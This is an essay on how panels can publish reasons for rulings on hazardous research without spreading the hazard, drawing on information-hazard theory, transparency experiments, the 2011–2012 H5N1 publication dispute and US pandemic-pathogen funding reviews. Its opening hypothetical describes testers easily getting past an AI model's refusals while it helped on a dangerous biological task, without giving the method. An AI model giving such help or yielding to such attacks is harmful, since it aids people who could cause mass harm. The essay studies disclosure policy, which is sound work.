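# Publishing reasoned rulings on hazardous technology without disclosing the hazards

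## Why the reasons for a decision can be dangerous to publish

Governments, courts, scientific journals and companies sometimes ask experts whether a dangerous piece of research or technology may go ahead. The public expects those experts to explain their answer, which they usually do in a *reasoned ruling*, a published decision that states the outcome, the test they applied, the evidence they relied on and how that evidence led to the outcome. Writing one takes time and may cause some embarrassment. When the ruling concerns hazardous technology, publishing it can also be dangerous, because an honest account of why something is dangerous can help a reader do it.

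Reviewers of pathogen research have faced this conflict, and so have judges who hear secret evidence. For a hypothetical example from artificial intelligence, suppose a company wants to let anyone download a large AI model it has trained. A panel of outside experts reads the test results and decides against release. In one test, people without special training got noticeably further on a dangerous biological task with the model's help, and the testers easily got past the model's refusals.

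The company wants to know why the panel ruled against its model. Other developers want to know whether their own models would fail, and the public wants to know whether the panel is overcautious or under someone's control. The panel could write that the model is too dangerous, which is true but nearly useless to them. Or it could name the task, the step at which the model helped and the method that got past the model's refusals. Those details would answer everyone's questions, but they would also help someone who wanted to do the same with a different model.

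### Open weights, and who decides on them

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them has the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix faults, close accounts or withdraw the model. *Open weights* are weights published for anyone to download, run and modify, and in practice nobody can recall them. A mistaken refusal therefore delays the release until the panel reverses it, which it can do the next month, but the panel cannot undo a mistaken release.

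Approvals with known remaining faults may well be harder to explain safely than refusals. After a refusal, readers learn about the weak points of a model they cannot get unless someone steals it. They also learn that a model of that kind can do what the panel describes, which matters to anyone who trains or modifies a similar one. After an approval, readers can have their own copy of the model, with every weakness the panel mentions, and the developer cannot repair that copy.

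The company that trained a model usually decides whether to publish its weights, within the law and with any outside advice it chooses to seek. A *release panel* is a group of experts, independent of the developer, that decides or advises on whether an AI model may be released. Publishing the panel's reasons can be dangerous whether a government has given it the power to forbid a release or it only gives advice.

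### True information that does harm

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people. It defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False alarms and bad advice also do harm, but they are a separate problem with an easier remedy, which is to get the facts right.

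Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, but an idea can be hazardous even without details. Bostrom argues that the idea of using fission to make a bomb might be all a well-prepared developer needs, because such a person can work out the rest. Even a demonstration that such a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it.

An *attention hazard* is the part of an information hazard that comes from pointing people to a dangerous possibility, even without saying how to realise it. It can arise even when the information is already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find out which are worth the effort, so anyone who identifies the potent ones shortens the search. He infers that the better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an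 attacker.

"It's already on the internet" is a weaker defence of publication than it sounds. Forum posts about what AI models might do are mostly uninformative. But when people who have seen confidential test results cite one ability out of dozens as the reason for a refusal, readers learn which ability those people considered most serious.

Withholding reasons can also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also says that he is not trying to determine how common or serious the harms from information are, or how they compare with its benefits. A panel that labels a deleted paragraph an "information hazard" has therefore only named a risk,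 and still has to show that deleting the paragraph did more good than harm.

### The parts of a ruling

A ruling has seven parts that a panel can publish or withhold separately: the outcome, the test, the evidence, the inference, any conditions, any dissent and the names of the deciders. These parts differ a good deal in what they reveal.

The public needs to know at least the *outcome*, because without it nobody can object, appeal or comply. A misuser can learn from a refusal that experts found a reason to refuse. This is an attention hazard, though a vague one if the panel does not say which field the danger is in. Hiding the outcome would rarely work, because people notice when an expected model is not released.

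The *test* is the question the panel asked. It might concern *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and publications already make possible. Publishing the test lets the public argue about whether it was the right question and lets developers see what they have to show. A test described in general terms gives a misuser almost no help, but a more precise description can help developers get around it. A developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it, and one that knows the exact test questions can train a model to do badly on them.

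Most of the hazardous data is in the evidence: the tasks, the model's answers, and the methods for getting past refusals. Outsiders also need the evidence most when judging whether the panel was right. Some of it helps them without being of much use to a misuser. Readers can judge the quality of a study from how many people took part, what the comparison group had to work with, and who ran the test. The content of the task is useful to a misuser but does little to help readers judge the study's quality. The size of the effect is useful to both, since the public can use it to judge how strong the case was and a misuser can learn from it how much help to expect.

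A panel could remove all the data from a ruling and still do damage in the *inference*, the passage that explains how it got from the evidence to the outcome. Suppose the panel writes that it used to rely on a certain obstacle to keep amateurs out, and that the model removes that obstacle. That sentence contains no recipe, but it is still an idea hazard because it identifies both the obstacle and the way past it. Yet the inference is also where a reader could see whether the panel weighed the contrary evidence or jumped to a conclusion.

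*Conditions* are hard to keep secret because someone has to obey them. If the panel will approve a model once the developer has strengthened a particular safeguard, the developer must know which one, and the public must know too in order to check compliance. But a misuser can infer from the same condition that the safeguard was failing. The panel could wait to publish until the developer had repaired an ordinary product, but waiting does not help with open weights, because anyone who downloaded an earlier version keeps the unrepaired copy.

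The public learns from a dissent that the question was close and what the best objection was. But a dissent also tends to come very close to disclosing the hazard. A member who would have allowed the release has to argue that the danger is overrated, most naturally by listing the steps that remain difficult. A member who wanted a stricter ruling describes what the majority underrated.

The *names* of the deciders let outsiders look for conflicts of interest and missing expertise. They contain no technical information, but a hostile reader can use them to work out whom to bribe, threaten or hack. Bostrom calls the risk that possessing information makes a person a target a "knowing-too-much hazard". In *Balancing Transparency and Security*, a presentation to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the bioethicist David Resnik (2020) said that confidentiality in peer review protects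 reviewers from retaliation and promotes candour. Both reasons also apply to panels. One compromise he lists is to share reviewers' comments without their names. The public could then read the arguments but not check for conflicts of interest, so somebody else would have to do that.

### What reasons are for

Because nearly every part of a reasoned ruling can be hazardous to publish, a panel might prefer to announce only the outcome. The loss from omitting the reasons would depend on the purpose they served.

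Writing down the reasons for a ruling helps catch mistakes. A panel member who has to write out each step may find that one does not hold, and a reader with different expertise may find an error that the whole panel missed. Catching mistakes requires more detail than any other purpose of giving reasons, because nobody can correct an analysis from a summary, but it does not require many readers. A dozen specialists with access to a *sealed annex*, the part of a ruling that only authorised readers may see, could find many of the mistakes. They would still miss some that other readers would catch, and specialists the panel picks may think much as it does.

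Accountability needs less detail and a wider readership. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections can be an effective means of oversight only if citizens at least have a right to information about how officials perform. Voters don't elect a release panel, but the minister or legislature that appoints it answers to them. To judge the panel, voters need to know what test it applied, whether it applied the same test to large and small companies, and how often it turned out to be wrong. The panel can publish all of this without revealing how a model helps to make a weapon.

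Later applicants read rulings to learn what a panel will allow. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is typically more general than the outcome it supports, so giving a reason commits the giver on cases that have not yet come up. If a panel refuses a model because it gives untrained people substantial help with a weapon, the panel has committed itself, at least provisionally, on every other model that does the same. Developers can use that commitment to plan. But the generality is also part of what makes a reason hazardous, because a misuser who cannot get the refused model could use the principle to identify others that would help.

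Reasons may also make a decision easier to accept for the people who dislike it, though the empirical evidence supports this less than one might hope.

Resnik puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes to restrict disclosure, because science and society depend so much on openness. When a panel cannot tell whether a passage is safe to publish, that seems like the right starting point for most of a ruling. It is harder to accept for the hazardous data, because publishing a passage, like publishing model weights, cannot be undone, while a panel can still release a passage it wrongly withheld. Resnik leaves open how to decide when the outcomes are uncertain, and he points out that different audiences have different needs. A panel could keep his burden of proof for the test, the outcome and the general course of the argument, but require much less justification for withholding a task description.

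### Secrets with public reasons

The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed the general form of this problem in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Democracy requires publicity, yet some policies that a democracy has good reason to adopt would fail if everyone knew their details. Thompson proposes that officials may keep a secret if they publicly justify keeping it. Citizens then know what kind of thing is being kept secret and why officials want it hidden, so they can object without seeing the secret itself.

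Under an older test from Kant, a policy towards other people is wrong if its guiding principle could not survive being public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this test is hypothetical and applies only to the principle, so it might leave room for actual secrecy. An official could pass it alone in an office. Thompson's version is stricter because it requires an actual justification to people who can answer back.

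*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops another of Thompson's claims, that the principles behind open government also supply some of the strongest arguments for keeping secrets. People disagree about which information they need in order to act as free citizens, so in a democracy legislation has to settle the question. The same law that gives citizens access to some documents also determines which others the state may withhold.

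The obvious worry is that the state then decides for itself what to keep secret. A case in the article suggests a partial remedy. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Belgrade organisation that had sought information from the Serbian Intelligence Agency. Serbia's Information Commissioner had ordered the agency to disclose the information, and the agency had not complied. The Court treated that defiance as a breach of the right to receive information. It could hold the agency to the Commissioner's order because someone outside the agency had decided what had to be disclosed.

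A release panel could meet Thompson's condition by publishing its rule for withholding, the harm it fears from each kind of withheld material, and the name of whoever checks that it follows the rule. Outsiders can debate whether a set of weapons questions should stay secret without reading it. But a justification that is too specific to one passage can disclose what the passage said. This would happen if the panel explained that it had removed a paragraph for naming the step at which the model was most helpful. Readers can infer things from a visible gap even without an explanation. It is safer for the panel to set its categories before any case arrives and to justify the categories.

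### Do published reasons win acceptance?

Social scientists have tested this with vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented story about a decision and rate the decision or whoever made it. The 2019 paper *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, applied this method to three Dutch regulators, for financial markets, health care and education. The researchers recruited 1,546 adults who roughly matched the Dutch population in age, gender and education, and assigned about 500 to each regulator.

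A control group read only a general description of the agency. Four other groups read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules and given it a second chance, and later read that it had imposed a sanction after all. The first of these groups read nothing more. The second also read how the agency had reached the sanction, including the hearings it held. The third read the main reason for the sanction, which was to protect vulnerable customers, clients or pupils, and the fourth read both. Everyone then filled in a nine-item scale of trust in the agency.

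Information about the decision slightly raised trust in the agency. Differences between the groups accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in trust after setting aside the other factors in the design (partial eta squared = 0.020). Adding the reason had no detectable further effect across the whole sample (p = 0.547).

The effect was not significant for the financial regulator, but for the education inspectorate, the group that read the reason trusted the agency more than the other informed groups did (p = 0.016). Participants also agreed less with the inspectorate's sanction and thought its decision the most difficult of the three. That would fit the researchers' theory that people examine arguments more closely when they are inclined to reject the conclusion. If so, reasons would matter most for hard and unpopular rulings, and a release panel would write many of those. But this is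 one result out of three, and the "reason" in the story was a single main point, much less than a reasoned ruling. The researchers also did not show anyone a decision with passages missing.

The distinction between reasons and process came from earlier Swedish work in which participants read about a school adopting new rules of conduct. They were given either the reasons for the rules or an account of the deliberations. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) found that people accepted the procedure significantly more readily when they were given careful reasons afterwards, even if the decision had been made behind closed doors. Opening the whole deliberation increased acceptance further only when the people deliberating argued respectfully and rationally, close to the democratic ideal.

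A release panel's deliberations are probably its most hazardous record, because in them experts work through how a model might do harm. If the Swedish result also applies to release panels, the panel can keep its deliberations closed without losing much acceptance, provided it explains its decision properly afterwards. Closed deliberations may even be more honest, if Resnik is right that confidentiality promotes candour.

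Complete secrecy, however, can also have drawbacks. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a randomised survey experiment in Germany prompted by the disputes over transatlantic trade agreements, found that non-transparent negotiation lowered public support for the resulting policy. Henning and Langenbach report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

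Other results should make a panel more cautious. In her 2014 dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, de Fine Licht concluded from five experiments that transparency can lower perceived legitimacy, most notably when a decision involves life and death, as rulings about weapons and pandemics do. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes another of her experiments, with over 1,000 participants, in which the effects varied by policy area, so findings about schools may not hold for biosecurity. In an online experiment with 929 participants on how AI systems allocate resources, Pfeuffer found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance, so even a good explanation is unlikely to satisfy a developer who has been refused.

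The most troubling finding comes from an experiment with 1,099 participants by de Fine Licht, in *Transparency actually*. People who believed that a decision process was transparent thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their belief depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and much less on how transparent the process was. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. A panel with secrets to keep may therefore be tempted to rely on such cues. An *attestation*, a public statement by someone who has read the full text on whether the redactions are justified and whether they change the conclusions, might reassure people more than twenty more pages of argument would, and might do so just as well if the argument were bad. Public acceptance is therefore a poor guide to whether a panel has published enough. The better case for giving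 reasons is that they expose mistakes and hold the deciders to account.

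## The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether two scientific journals should publish two papers about bird flu. The board, a committee of experts in biology, law, security and other fields, advises federal agencies on research that people could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power over the journals, so it could only make recommendations. It recommended against full publication, reversed itself about four months later, and gave its reasons publicly both times.

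The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

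### From redaction to full publication

Fouchier made his main result public before the board saw either paper. He reported it in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" and that the press seized on the story. On 12 October, couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight board members, who were told to destroy them after review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks.

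The NIH announced the result on 20 December, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors. The government promised to find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. In effect, the public would get a *gist*, a summary of the withheld material without its sensitive detail, and approved readers would get a sealed annex.

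On 20 January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers announced that they would pause this kind of work for 60 days. The board published its explanation online on 31 January, and both journals printed it in February.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not workable for these papers, given how urgently public health workers needed the information. They preferred full disclosure, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security. Waters reported in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* that Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, announced on 29 February that the government would ask the board to reconsider.

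The authors revised their papers and the board met again, in closed session, on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications. The HHS Secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, had accepted both recommendations by 20 April. Fouchier's paper appeared second, in a special issue of *Science*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuller Story of H5N1 Mutations Studies Now Publicly Available* (2012) describes that special issue as effectively ending the debate over the delay.

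### The January explanation

The board's explanation, *Adaptations of avian flu virus are a cause for concern* (2012), lists 22 board members as its authors. It clearly states the outcome and that the board was unanimous. It also states the test: the board asked whether the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits, and concluded that it would.

The members gave several reasons. Until these experiments, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. If someone used the details to make such a virus, it might cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. The world needed a warning so that it could prepare, but the members thought the basic result would be warning enough. They conceded that scientists normally publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, and that the recommendation had no precedent in the life sciences.

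The members gave little support for their conclusion. They wrote that the potential harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits, but they didn't say how likely they thought misuse was, or how much the details would help someone who already had the skill to try. They acknowledged that the research might improve the response to a natural outbreak, but didn't discuss whether laboratories that monitor wild viruses would need the details they wanted removed. Some of this would have been risky to publish, but a rough estimate of the likelihood of misuse, or an answer to the monitoring argument, would have given a misuser almost no information.

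The most alarming claim in the January ruling was open to dispute. The board's members wrote that in one case the modified virus had remained highly pathogenic, meaning able to cause severe disease. Flu specialists outside the review could not check this, because the evidence was in the part that the board wanted to withhold. In March, with revised papers and Fouchier and Kawaoka there to answer questions, most of the board concluded that the viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Six members still thought that Fouchier's virus was both.

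### Whether the ruling spread the finding

The board deliberately told readers of two of the world's most prominent journals that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because health authorities can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. Fouchier had also already announced his result months earlier. In Bostrom's terms, the board published the idea while trying to withhold the data.

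Redaction works only if the data are hard to reconstruct from the idea. Some participants at the WHO meeting thought they were not, because the laboratories had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what had been removed. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that even someone with the published methods would need further knowledge and skill to make such a virus. Redaction could therefore have stopped only people skilled enough to follow the full papers but not skilled enough to fill the gaps. The case for it depends heavily on how many such people there are, which the board did not estimate in January or in March.

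The ruling also drew attention to the papers. The members compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s, and by the end of February Waters was quoting a description of the papers as the "two most famous unpublished manuscripts in modern science history". It is hard to separate the ruling's effect from that of the conference and the press coverage. Still, someone looking to misuse the research would learn more from the unanimous verdict of 22 reviewers than from a scientist's remark about his own virus.

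### The March findings

The board explained its reversal at greater length. The NSABB (2012) said in a short statement that additional information had changed its weighing of risks and benefits, and its fuller findings gave the majority's and minority's reasons separately. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that the data might help health authorities monitor the virus and choose vaccines. It also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

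The board's published test had also changed. In January the board had asked whether harm exceeded benefit. In March it presumed that research should be shared openly unless the risk was significant and near-term, or too grave for any benefit to justify. The board later wrote that it had used the same analytic tools throughout. If so, it had described its test incompletely in at least one of the two texts, and a researcher with a similar paper would have had trouble predicting the next ruling.

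Much of the new evidence was secret. The board had seen unpublished data on the spread of the virus and heard a classified briefing from security officials. The public learned that the data and the briefing existed and roughly what they concerned. The Congressional Research Service observes that the board did not state how much weight it gave to each factor.

The March findings also show how a dissent can disclose a hazard. The minority wrote that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and briefly explained why Kawaoka's would do so less. The majority described the kind of additional information that Fouchier must not include. Both passages helped the public see what divided the board. But the journals then published the papers, so someone planning misuse could read them alongside an expert opinion on which was more useful and what it lacked.

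### Why the plan for approved readers failed

The January advice depended on a system for sharing the full details only with people who needed them, and no such system existed. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals would consider leaving out data only if those people could get it. Somebody had to decide who qualified, deliver the details securely to laboratories around the world, and keep hundreds of readers from passing them on. The participants at the WHO meeting thought nobody could set this up quickly.

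Under a 2011 WHO agreement, governments had also promised to share flu virus samples and the benefits of the research that uses them. A country that had sent samples abroad might object to having to apply for permission to read the results, and might stop sending samples.

Under US export controls, publishing the full details to the whole world could be lawful when sending them to a few trusted laboratories was not. The rules exempt "fundamental research", which scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The Congressional Research Service explains that research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Giving technical details to a foreign national can then count as an export, even inside the United States, and may require a licence.

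CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reports that US and Dutch export controls took effect once both authors had agreed to submit redacted papers, because redacted publication no longer counted as full sharing. The Dutch controls outlasted the American ones. In early April, after the board had reversed itself, Fouchier apologised to a meeting in London for being unable to discuss his work in detail, according to WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). He argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt, and at first planned to submit the paper without a licence. KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study* recounts a Dutch official's warning that this could bring up to six years in prison. Fouchier applied under protest, and CIDRAP's *Dutch officials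 approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that the government had granted the licence.

Freedom of information law raised the opposite difficulty. A US federal agency must release its records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. Classified records are exempt, but these papers were unclassified. An agency that held the full texts for approved readers would have needed another exemption, and might have had to defend it in court. The board wrote only that many of the open questions about such a scheme were legal, so it is unclear how much this difficulty affected the decision.

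When the board asked about progress at the March meeting, officials said they had not yet found a suitable mechanism. HHS eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers. In November the board described the choice as "binary", between publishing openly and restricting severely, for example by classifying the work. In the March findings it urged the government to build a scheme for future cases, but did not say whether the lack of one had affected the votes. The lack may well have affected them, since the option every member had preferred in the first review was no longer available.

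### The objections and the replies

Fouchier thought redaction would harm the people best placed to stop a pandemic. In *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* he argues that countries that find the same changes in wild viruses should act aggressively to stamp out the outbreak, so they need to know what to look for. He also says terrorists have much easier options. This is a fair answer about terrorists but a weaker one about a well-equipped government, and it does not address accidents at honest laboratories that repeat the work. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and its editors said they would not consider redacting key details from any paper in future.

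Paul Keim, the board's chair, replied that the board had never meant to keep the details from people with a legitimate need. He called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous" in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The minority in March answered the monitoring argument by saying that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so health workers who watched for the published changes could miss others. They added that existing monitoring was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. The majority conceded that more research was needed to confirm the benefits. The immediate help to monitoring looks more like a reasonable hope than an established benefit.

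Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the reversal, also attacked how the board had reached it. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his complaint that the meeting included nobody from the front line of flu monitoring, although monitoring was a main argument for publication. He also said that the classified briefing had influenced many members and was one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected the charge of bias point by point, saying that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

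An outsider with the guest list and the agenda could judge part of that quarrel, but judging the briefing required a security clearance. A cleared reader with no stake in the result could have compared the briefing with the findings and published an attestation. The WHO participants had done something similar for the papers in February, when they compared the full and redacted versions and reported their view, though some of them were directly involved in the research or its oversight.

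By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were over and Fouchier had announced his result. The NIH had not recognised the potential for misuse until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. The board urged agencies to look for such problems before and during research, and the government adopted a policy of regular review that same March. Two years later, however, Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, found no consensus on how to oversee such work (Ehrlich 2014, *H5N1*).

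## US reviews of enhanced pandemic pathogen research

After the dispute over the bird flu papers, US officials tried to judge such experiments before they were funded. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and the NIH found 21 affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework for deciding which of these experiments it would fund. Agencies referred four projects under the framework between 2018 and 2024, and HHS has explained each decision in a few sentences.

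### How the framework worked

The framework covered *enhanced pandemic pathogens*, which are potential pandemic pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent. Naturally occurring viruses did not count, however dangerous. A proposal fell under the framework if the funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure. Scientific reviewers first judged the proposal as they would any other. If the funding agency still wanted to support it and thought the framework applied, the agency referred it to a multidisciplinary review group at HHS. The group weighed the risks and benefits and made a nonbinding recommendation. The agency then decided whether to fund the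 research, wrote any extra safeguards into the terms of the grant, and reported its decision to the group and to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The group could review only projects that an agency referred to it. NIAID, the NIH's infectious disease institute, made every referral up to September 2022 and funded more of this research than any other part of the NIH. HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". The Congressional Research Service (2022) found no public data on how many projects, if any, agencies had referred and then withdrawn.

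A decision not to refer a project could therefore matter more than anything the group decided, and outsiders would not normally hear of it. In one example from GAO, NIH staff did not refer a grant that funded EcoHealth Alliance's research on bat coronaviruses. They reasoned that the viruses did not meet the definition because nobody had shown they could infect people. The NIH gave that explanation in response to an inquiry from Congress. The explanation is one sentence long, critics can dispute it, and it would not help anyone planning harm.

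HHS did publish its test, which had eight criteria:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
- The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents.
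- They will communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding lets the government manage the risks throughout.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

A misuser learns nothing from this list. An applicant learns what to argue, though not how good the argument has to be.

In its January 2017 guidance, the White House told agencies to make their reviews transparent to the public "to the maximum extent possible". But this applied to "funded projects", so a department could reject a project without saying anything publicly and still comply.

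### How the first approvals became public

The public learned of the first two approvals from a journalist's story in *Science* on 8 February 2019, summarised in KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*. The projects belonged to Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, whose papers had started the dispute in 2011. HHS had notified Kawaoka's group in October 2018 and Fouchier's in January 2019, according to *Studies of Deadly Flu Virus, Once Banned, Are Set to Resume*, a New York Times report republished by Pulse Uganda.

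The newspaper asked HHS on two successive days why it had not announced the approvals, and officials did not explain. Spokeswomen for HHS and the NIH replied that the government had announced the end of the pause in December 2017. The government had not approved any project at that point. The NIH added that it does not usually issue news releases about grants but lists them in its public database, RePORTER. Such a database mainly helps people who already know what to look for.

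Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected in the Washington Post on 27 February. *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, summarises their argument that the government must keep the public informed because of the risks. HHS and the NIH soon publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to a *Science* article published a year later and excerpted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

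### What the critics wanted published

The two critics developed their case the following January in a journal article, *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020). They accepted that the NIH has good reason not to publish its reviews of ordinary grants. If reviewers choose badly among ordinary proposals, a better project goes unfunded. But mistakenly approving work on an enhanced pathogen could start an epidemic among people who had no part in the research. Inglesby and Lipsitch thought this risk justified more openness than the NIH offers for other grants.

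Inglesby and Lipsitch complained that HHS had not named the reviewers. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the group had the ten kinds of expertise the framework called for, which ranged from biosafety to law and ethics. The NIH, by contrast, names the members of its ordinary review committees. Inglesby and Lipsitch also wanted most of the experts to come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies, which would be easiest to achieve by choosing academics and staff of non-profit organisations.

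HHS had also released no quantitative or qualitative analysis of the risks and benefits. They argued that without one, neither scientists nor the public could understand why the research was acceptable. They asked HHS to publish the analyses for the projects it had already approved.

For future projects, they wanted the government to publish the assessment, "including any dissenting views", before providing any money. This is their most demanding proposal, and it would most change what the public can do, because someone who finds a flaw in the reasoning may then be able to prevent the experiment rather than only complain after it has been funded. Inglesby (2020), in *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*, proposed letting the public comment before funding. The two also wanted the NIH director or the HHS Secretary to sign each approval, because outsiders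 could not tell how senior the responsible official was.

The article's proposal would have let researchers withhold details that might help competitors, as long as readers could still understand the decision. HHS would have presumed against sharing the enhanced pathogens or the materials for making them. But the proposal has no rule for a risk assessment that would itself help someone misuse the research, and a good assessment might well do so.

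### The case for confidentiality

The NSABB, which had advised on the bird flu papers, discussed the problem at a meeting on 23 and 24 January 2020. The programme (NSABB, 2020) listed the two critics, officials from HHS and the NIH, and Rebecca Moritz, a biosafety official at Kawaoka's university. It also listed a talk by David Resnik on the ethics of balancing transparency and security.

*How much should the public be told about research into risky viruses?*, an NPR report from the days before the meeting, carried by WHYY, gives the officials' reasons. Carrie Wolinetz of the NIH said government rules protect discussions held before an award. The rules stop rival scientists from stealing an applicant's idea and let reviewers criticise it bluntly. The report adds that it may be unwise to tell everyone about an idea for a study that is too alarming to fund. Publicising the idea would be an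 attention hazard, and this concern applies more strongly to refusals than to approvals.

Moritz had the best argument for withholding part of the review. She explained that applicants must tell the government how someone might misuse their research. Anyone who wanted to misuse it would have less to work out after reading that description. She also said that a laboratory might have to keep specific security requirements secret.

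The scientists under review were open to some public disclosure. Fouchier said he would not mind the public knowing a "coarse outline" of his plans. Kawaoka thought the NIH should announce the funding and disclose the review process, as long as this did not endanger security or his staff.

Wolinetz also said that the NIH expected researchers who passed the review to publish their results openly, as usual. The government would thus keep its assessment of an experiment secret while its grantees published the experiment. It is therefore hard to justify keeping the whole review secret to prevent misuse, since the papers would contain far more technical detail than a ruling needs. This does not refute Moritz's argument, because a paper reports what the researchers did and need not explain how someone else could use the work to cause harm.

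### What HHS discloses about the four reviews

HHS now describes all four projects on one web page. NIAID referred two of them in 2018, both on how bird flu viruses spread. The review group found them acceptable "with recommended changes to increase the potential benefits while decreasing risks". HHS says that NIAID made the changes part of the terms of the awards, but does not say what the benefits, risks or changes were.

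HHS adds on the page that no feasible and equally effective method would have answered the same question at less risk, which repeats the fourth criterion almost word for word. It also says that the projects had passed scientific review and that the type of funding allowed HHS to manage risk, which covers two more criteria. Readers have to infer from the approval that the reviewers were satisfied on the other five, including whether the laboratories could do the work safely.

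Anyone can look up the projects in RePORTER and find their awards and the resulting papers and patents. A virologist who knows the subject could try to think of a safer method, but she could not tell whether the reviewers had considered it or, if so, why they had rejected it. Nor could she judge from the published papers whether the research had delivered the benefits that justified it, because HHS never stated what benefits it expected.

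GAO, an outside reviewer, examined the documents for both awards and found that NIAID's terms matched the group's recommendations, which included extra reporting by the researchers. This gave the public a limited attestation, covering whether NIAID had followed the advice but not whether the advice was sound.

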